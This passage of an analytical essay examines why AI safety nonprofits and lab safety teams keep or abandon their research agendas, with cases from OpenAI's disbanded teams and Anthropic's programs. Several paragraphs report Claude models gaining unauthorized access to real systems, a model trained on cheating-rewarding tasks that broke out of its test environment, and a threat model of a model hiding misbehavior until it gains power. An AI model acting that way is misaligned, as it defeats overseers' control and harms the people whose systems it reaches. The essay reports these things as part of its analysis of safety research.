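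Nobody knows those two percentages. If researchers did, they could correct the count by dividing nine by 0.9 and three by 0.1, which gives 10 and 30. A better approach would be to take every small AI safety nonprofit that the main funders supported in a given year and interview all of them five years later, including those that had closed. The interviewer should ask whether each group had changed its agenda and when it last considered another. Groups that kept their agenda after seriously considering leaving it may have passed the restart test, which groups that never considered leaving have not taken.

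This bias affects some channels more than others. A dispute over a grant leaves letters and a decision, but a nonprofit that hired only people who agreed with its founder may never have had a dispute to record. Hiring and leaders' commitments could therefore matter more than the known cases suggest.

### The channels in order

For small nonprofits, the evidence supports ranking the channels in this order, from strongest to weakest: hiring, reputation with donors, specialized skills, leaders' public commitments, grant terms, and code and data. The top and bottom rankings are more certain than those in the middle.

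**Hiring** comes first because it affects both sides of the decision, lowering w and raising S. CLR kept its purpose through two changes in leadership, and the researcher it hired for its experimental team in 2025 came from its own summer fellowship. ARC says it wants people who could contribute to its research agenda, but it doesn't require earlier work on AI safety, so it may recruit people with more varied views than a group that hires only from the field. Conjecture's departures show that staff may leave with an agenda when the organization drops it. No study has measured whether recruits at these organizations share a threat model, so this ranking is based on inference.

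**Reputation with donors** is a close second. MIRI's recent finances show how much can depend on one gift, and ALTER also depends on a few funders. But donors can also support a change of agenda. Someone from Redwood's main funder encouraged a new agenda, and donors rewarded METR for leaving ARC. For a nonprofit with a single donor and less than six months of savings, this channel probably comes first, because losing that donor would force the nonprofit to close.

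**Specialized skills** come third. They helped lead Redwood into interpretability and probably discourage ARC from taking up experimental work, although ARC has begun to recruit people with some machine learning experience. Research on scientists who change subjects also suggests that moving far from familiar work is difficult. Skills don't rank higher because Redwood succeeded quickly with control, at least when the new work still consists of experiments on language models.

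**Leaders' public commitments** are the hardest channel to rank. Redwood's leaders published their first project, apologized for overstating its results and later told podcast listeners that they regretted its successor. MIRI's leaders have also reversed themselves in public. But these examples are little help in estimating how many others kept quiet, because leaders who feel unable to admit a mistake don't discuss it publicly. Commitments rank above grant terms because a founder's promise may not have a known end date, as a grant does.

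**Grant terms** mostly delay a pivot. ALTER, for example, expects separate funding for its researcher Vanessa Kosoy to last until about the end of 2027. That funding may protect her work if ALTER's priorities change, but it doesn't prevent ALTER from spending other money differently. Renewals can prolong the delay, but which grants a nonprofit can renew depends largely on its reputation.

**Code and data** matter least. Greenblatt wrote the software for Redwood's first control study as long, untidy notebooks and saw no need to clean them up. Researchers lose little when they abandon code like that, and AI agents are making even better code easier to replace. A nonprofit whose main product is a long series of comparable measurements would lose more by abandoning it, but few small groups have built such a series.

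## Which channels matter most in lab teams

An AI company pays its safety teams, sets their headcount and decides how much computing power they can use. It can dissolve a team even when everyone on it still believes in the work, and it can move a researcher to another department on the same salary, even against her wishes.

Lab teams rarely need donors or grants, so those two channels have little effect on them. Their research depends on what the company needs for its products, what its reviewers will let staff publish, and which dangers its safety framework requires it to test for. Lab teams also get evidence that outsiders don't, because they can study a model while it is still training, and each new model may behave in ways nobody expected.

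### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly set up safety teams and later broken them up. The best known is Superalignment, which it announced on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company warned that AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade, and aimed to learn how to control such AI within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI dedicated 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date to the problem.

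The team's agenda was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast computing power to scale up its work. Staff would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and would automate the search for bad behavior and its internal causes. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that their methods caught the worst problems.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

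The AGI Readiness team ended that October. It had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person at most kinds of work. Its leader, Brundage, wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that neither was ready. He added that the team's economists would report to OpenAI's new chief economist, the other staff would join various teams, and some projects would pass to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building.

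Those projects soon needed a new team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had moved Mission Alignment's seven employees elsewhere, less than a year and a half after creating the team to promote the company's mission. Achiam became chief futurist, and by August he had left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

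People disagree about whether a fourth team, OpenAI's Preparedness, has ended. It assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but according to both accounts, senior staff in separate areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, are taking responsibility for the work.

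### Why the pledge did not hold

The Superalignment pledge was public, specified an amount and a deadline, and had a co-founder's name attached, but it still failed to secure the team's computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said the team never received anything close to the promised amount.

One of them said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge could have meant 20 units a year for four years, 5 units a year, or one or two units a year at first and most of the 20 in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until the summer of 2026 without breaking its word. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to work on the problem and expected many teams to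 contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might have counted toward the 20 percent.

The words "to date" weakened the pledge further, because they fixed the amount while OpenAI kept buying chips. Even on the most generous reading, if the company's computing power doubled each year, the team's share would shrink from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth.

OpenAI also reassessed its computing budget every quarter, so a four-year promise had to last through 16 reviews. If each review independently had a 90 percent chance of leaving the team's share intact, the chance that all 16 would do so was only 19 percent. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but Kahn's sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

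Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start.

A small nonprofit with a restricted grant is in some ways better protected than a lab team, because its grant agreement specifies an amount and a payment schedule. The Superalignment team had no such agreement with its employer. The executives who controlled the chips also decided whether they had kept their promise of computing power, and they risked only embarrassment if they broke it.

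No source told Kahn that OpenAI had found superintelligence less dangerous, or that an automated alignment researcher had proved a bad idea. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had left room for such a change by saying it expected research priorities to "evolve substantially" as the team learned more. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did offer a different view of the research, emphasizing rigorous testing and learning from experience with current models. Kahn contrasted this with developing theoretical approaches to future models.

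Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. A team's research can also continue after the team ends. Holmes noted in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI had moved the researchers into its wider research arm, where they might have more influence on the models than in a separate team. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there that August. He described those who left as individually giving up.

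### How the switching rule changes

A company can usually change a safety team's agenda more easily than a nonprofit can. The switching cost S is lower if unwilling staff can move to other departments and the company's engineers can build new tools. L, the expected loss of outside support, is lower because no donor has to approve the change. Both can still be high if researchers resign in protest, as some did at OpenAI.

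The larger difference is in G, the yearly gain from the new agenda. A nonprofit's leaders can define the gain as a reduction in danger, but a company also counts what the change does for its products. Its version of the rule is

w × (v × G + P) × H > S + L

Here v is the value the company puts on a unit of safety gain, and P is the yearly gain to its products, including faster releases and fewer embarrassing failures. Both G and P can be negative.

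In the invented cases below, the company weighs the evidence fairly (w = 1), values safety gains at half their worth (v = 0.5) and looks two years ahead (H = 2). S and L total 25 units, where one unit is a month of one researcher's work.

| New agenda | G per year | P per year | Company's gain over two years | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better for safety, neutral for products | 30 | 0 | 30 | Switch |
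| Worse for safety, better for products | −10 | 20 | 30 | Switch |
| Better for safety, worse for products | 30 | −10 | 10 | Stay |

The company can't tell the first two cases apart, although one reduces danger and the other increases it. In the third, the team's leaders would choose the new agenda, but the company holds them to the old one. A lab team may therefore change its agenda often without following the evidence about threats. Frequent change is good evidence that S and L are low, but weak evidence about whether the new work is better.

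Commercial pressure on research seems to have grown. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from it, but thought this would probably be harder now. The Next Web reported that in 2026, as OpenAI prepared to go public, Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

That July, the company also put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report* quotes a memo in which the chief research officer said demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training and releasing models faster. Faster releases favor research that can finish before the next model comes out.

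Such a merger can also help safety work, because specialists who sit with the engineers can change a model as it develops, whereas a central team may write warnings that nobody acts on. In August 2026, shortly after the disputed changes to Preparedness, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of its cyber capabilities. The new arrangement evidently didn't prevent this slowdown, though OpenAI has not said who made the decision. But a merger may leave no single team with a view of all the risks.

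OpenAI reorganized its staff but kept the same list of risks. It told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. A safety framework can thus preserve a threat model after the team that first worked on it has gone.

### How fast a company can move people

Anthropic made a much larger move in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defenses, which its security team began in early April. The company's newest models had become worth stealing, and its use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most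 had done so by early summer.

A small nonprofit could not move 150 people onto an urgent problem and then return them a few months later. But the episode is weak evidence about safety researchers. Most of those who moved had been building products, and their new work suited their engineering skills. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security, but they came from teams that train models, and Anthropic has not said how many moved. Nobody in this account had to give up a safety agenda they had spent years developing. A closer test would be whether a company could permanently move an interpretability team to work on access restrictions, and how many members would stay.

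The move also began before Anthropic's best-known shock of the year, its July disclosure that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company then paused its riskier training environments and outside tests of unreleased models, and built a classifier to stop models from trying to escape. It later acknowledged that it had no warning of misbehavior this severe from its pre-release checks, and added tests for it.

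These incidents also led to research that an outside group would struggle to do. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came partly from training tasks that reward cheating, so its researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the new model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A nonprofit could build imitation tasks, but it would not usually have access to the company's real ones.

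Regular incidents make it harder for a lab team to ignore evidence, so w should be higher than in an isolated group. But incidents draw attention to dangers that current models already show. A model that behaves well until it has more power, as in the nonprofit's threat model, would produce no incident for a team to investigate. A team that based its agenda on each new model's behavior might respond quickly to visible failures but never prepare for a model like this.

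### Publication review

A company can influence research without giving orders. A former OpenAI employee, whom Transformer did not name, described policy, communications and legal staff reviewing papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not accuracy. He said this shaped which projects people would take on, because a researcher who expected to fail the review would ask, "Why would I pour all this time into it?"

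Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects. One is worth 10 units if published and has a 90 percent chance of approval. The other is more critical and is worth 15 units if published, but has a 50 percent chance of approval. The expected values are 9 and 7.5, so she chooses the first. The reviewers have influenced which project she pursues, even if they never reject a paper.

The effect is weaker if unpublished results are also useful inside the company. If half of each project's value comes from improving the company's own models, the first project is worth 9.5 and the critical project 11.25, so she chooses the critical one. Publication review should therefore matter most for work aimed at outsiders, such as advice to governments.

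Brundage's experience fits this. He did policy research, and he said he left OpenAI partly because it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about. His account is more balanced than the anonymous one. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules, thought some limits were reasonable, and said only that the constraints had become too much for him.

OpenAI disputes the broader claim that it discourages open discussion. Around the start of October 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said in a statement that its staff debate safety every day and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (reproduced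 in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It also cited its published research on whether people can monitor how advanced models reason.

Outsiders can't yet tell which account of the dismissals is right. The published papers show that OpenAI allows some research on serious risks, but they can't show which projects researchers never started. A confidential survey of staff at several companies could identify projects they had dropped because they expected trouble with review.

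### Anthropic's interpretability research

Anthropic has worked on interpretability since soon after its founding in 2021. Its program is the clearest example of a lab agenda that has lasted without a product to justify it, which suggests that companies can't always redirect research easily.

The interpretability agenda may have lasted because it is useful, in which case it would pass the restart test. Interpretability exposed hidden misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in August 2026 Anthropic was using it to study whether the models in the July incidents knew they had reached real systems. But Anthropic was also investigating the incidents by rerunning the models in slightly altered environments, which doesn't require interpretability. It would help to know which method answered more of the questions and how much work each took.

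Support from senior leaders is another explanation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has publicly tied the company's reputation to interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders, according to Transformer. If he is right, those leaders have influenced research well beyond their own staff. Superalignment also had a senior sponsor in Sutskever, but he lost a dispute with OpenAI's chief executive. An agenda at Anthropic that depends on Amodei could end as suddenly as Superalignment did if he left or changed his mind.

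Hiring probably helped too, since Anthropic looked for interpretability managers who were already enthusiastic about the agenda. Google DeepMind's team saw much of the same evidence and publicly gave up on complete reverse-engineering, but it too still does interpretability. The researchers themselves argued for that change, so a lab's agenda can follow the evidence when the company lets the team decide. At both companies, the field's name has been more stable than its methods, so a long-lived program may have changed more than its title suggests.

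### Lab teams and small nonprofits compared

The table ranks the channels by how strongly each ties an organization to its research agenda. Confidence is high when an entry follows from how the organization is funded, medium when documented AI safety cases support it, and low when those cases conflict or the entry rests mainly on inference.

| Channel | Small nonprofits | Confidence | Lab teams | Confidence |
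|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1 | Medium | 3 | Low |
| Reputation with donors | 2 | Medium | Hardly applies | High |
| Specialized skills | 3 | Low | 2 | Medium |
| Leaders' public commitments | 4 | Low | 4 | Low |
| Grant terms | 5 | Low | Hardly applies | High |
| Code and data | 6 | Medium | 7 | Low |
| Product needs | Not ranked | – | 1 | Medium |
| Safety framework | Not ranked | – | 5 | Low |
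| Publication review | Not ranked | – | 6 | Low |

Product needs matter most in lab teams because they influence who gets staff and computing power. They protect research that helps the company release models and leave other research vulnerable to cuts, so they can end an agenda as easily as preserve it. Confidence in this ranking is only medium, partly because of Anthropic's interpretability program.

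Skills rank above hiring because they visibly shaped Google DeepMind's pivot. Like-minded recruits have less power in a company than in a twelve-person nonprofit, because executives can overrule them or merge them with another team. Companies can also recruit more widely. In 2023, OpenAI invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to join Superalignment.

Leaders' commitments rank the same in both columns, but for different reasons. A nonprofit's founder usually has the power to keep her promise, and the difficulty is admitting that she should break it. In a company, the person who makes the promise may not control the budget, as the Superalignment team discovered. When the chief executive makes the promise, this channel could rank as high as second.

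A safety framework ranks fifth because it seldom requires a particular method. It would rank first for a team whose job is to test models for the dangers the framework lists, and near the top in a ranking of what preserves threat models. Anthropic's public roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and many of these goals need work from several departments. Goals this broad give the company a lasting reason to pay attention to a safety team without fixing the team's agenda.

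Publication review ranks below the framework because it mostly affects work meant for outsiders, though it might rank second for a policy team. Code and data rank last again, since a team that loses its computing power can't make much use of its existing tools.
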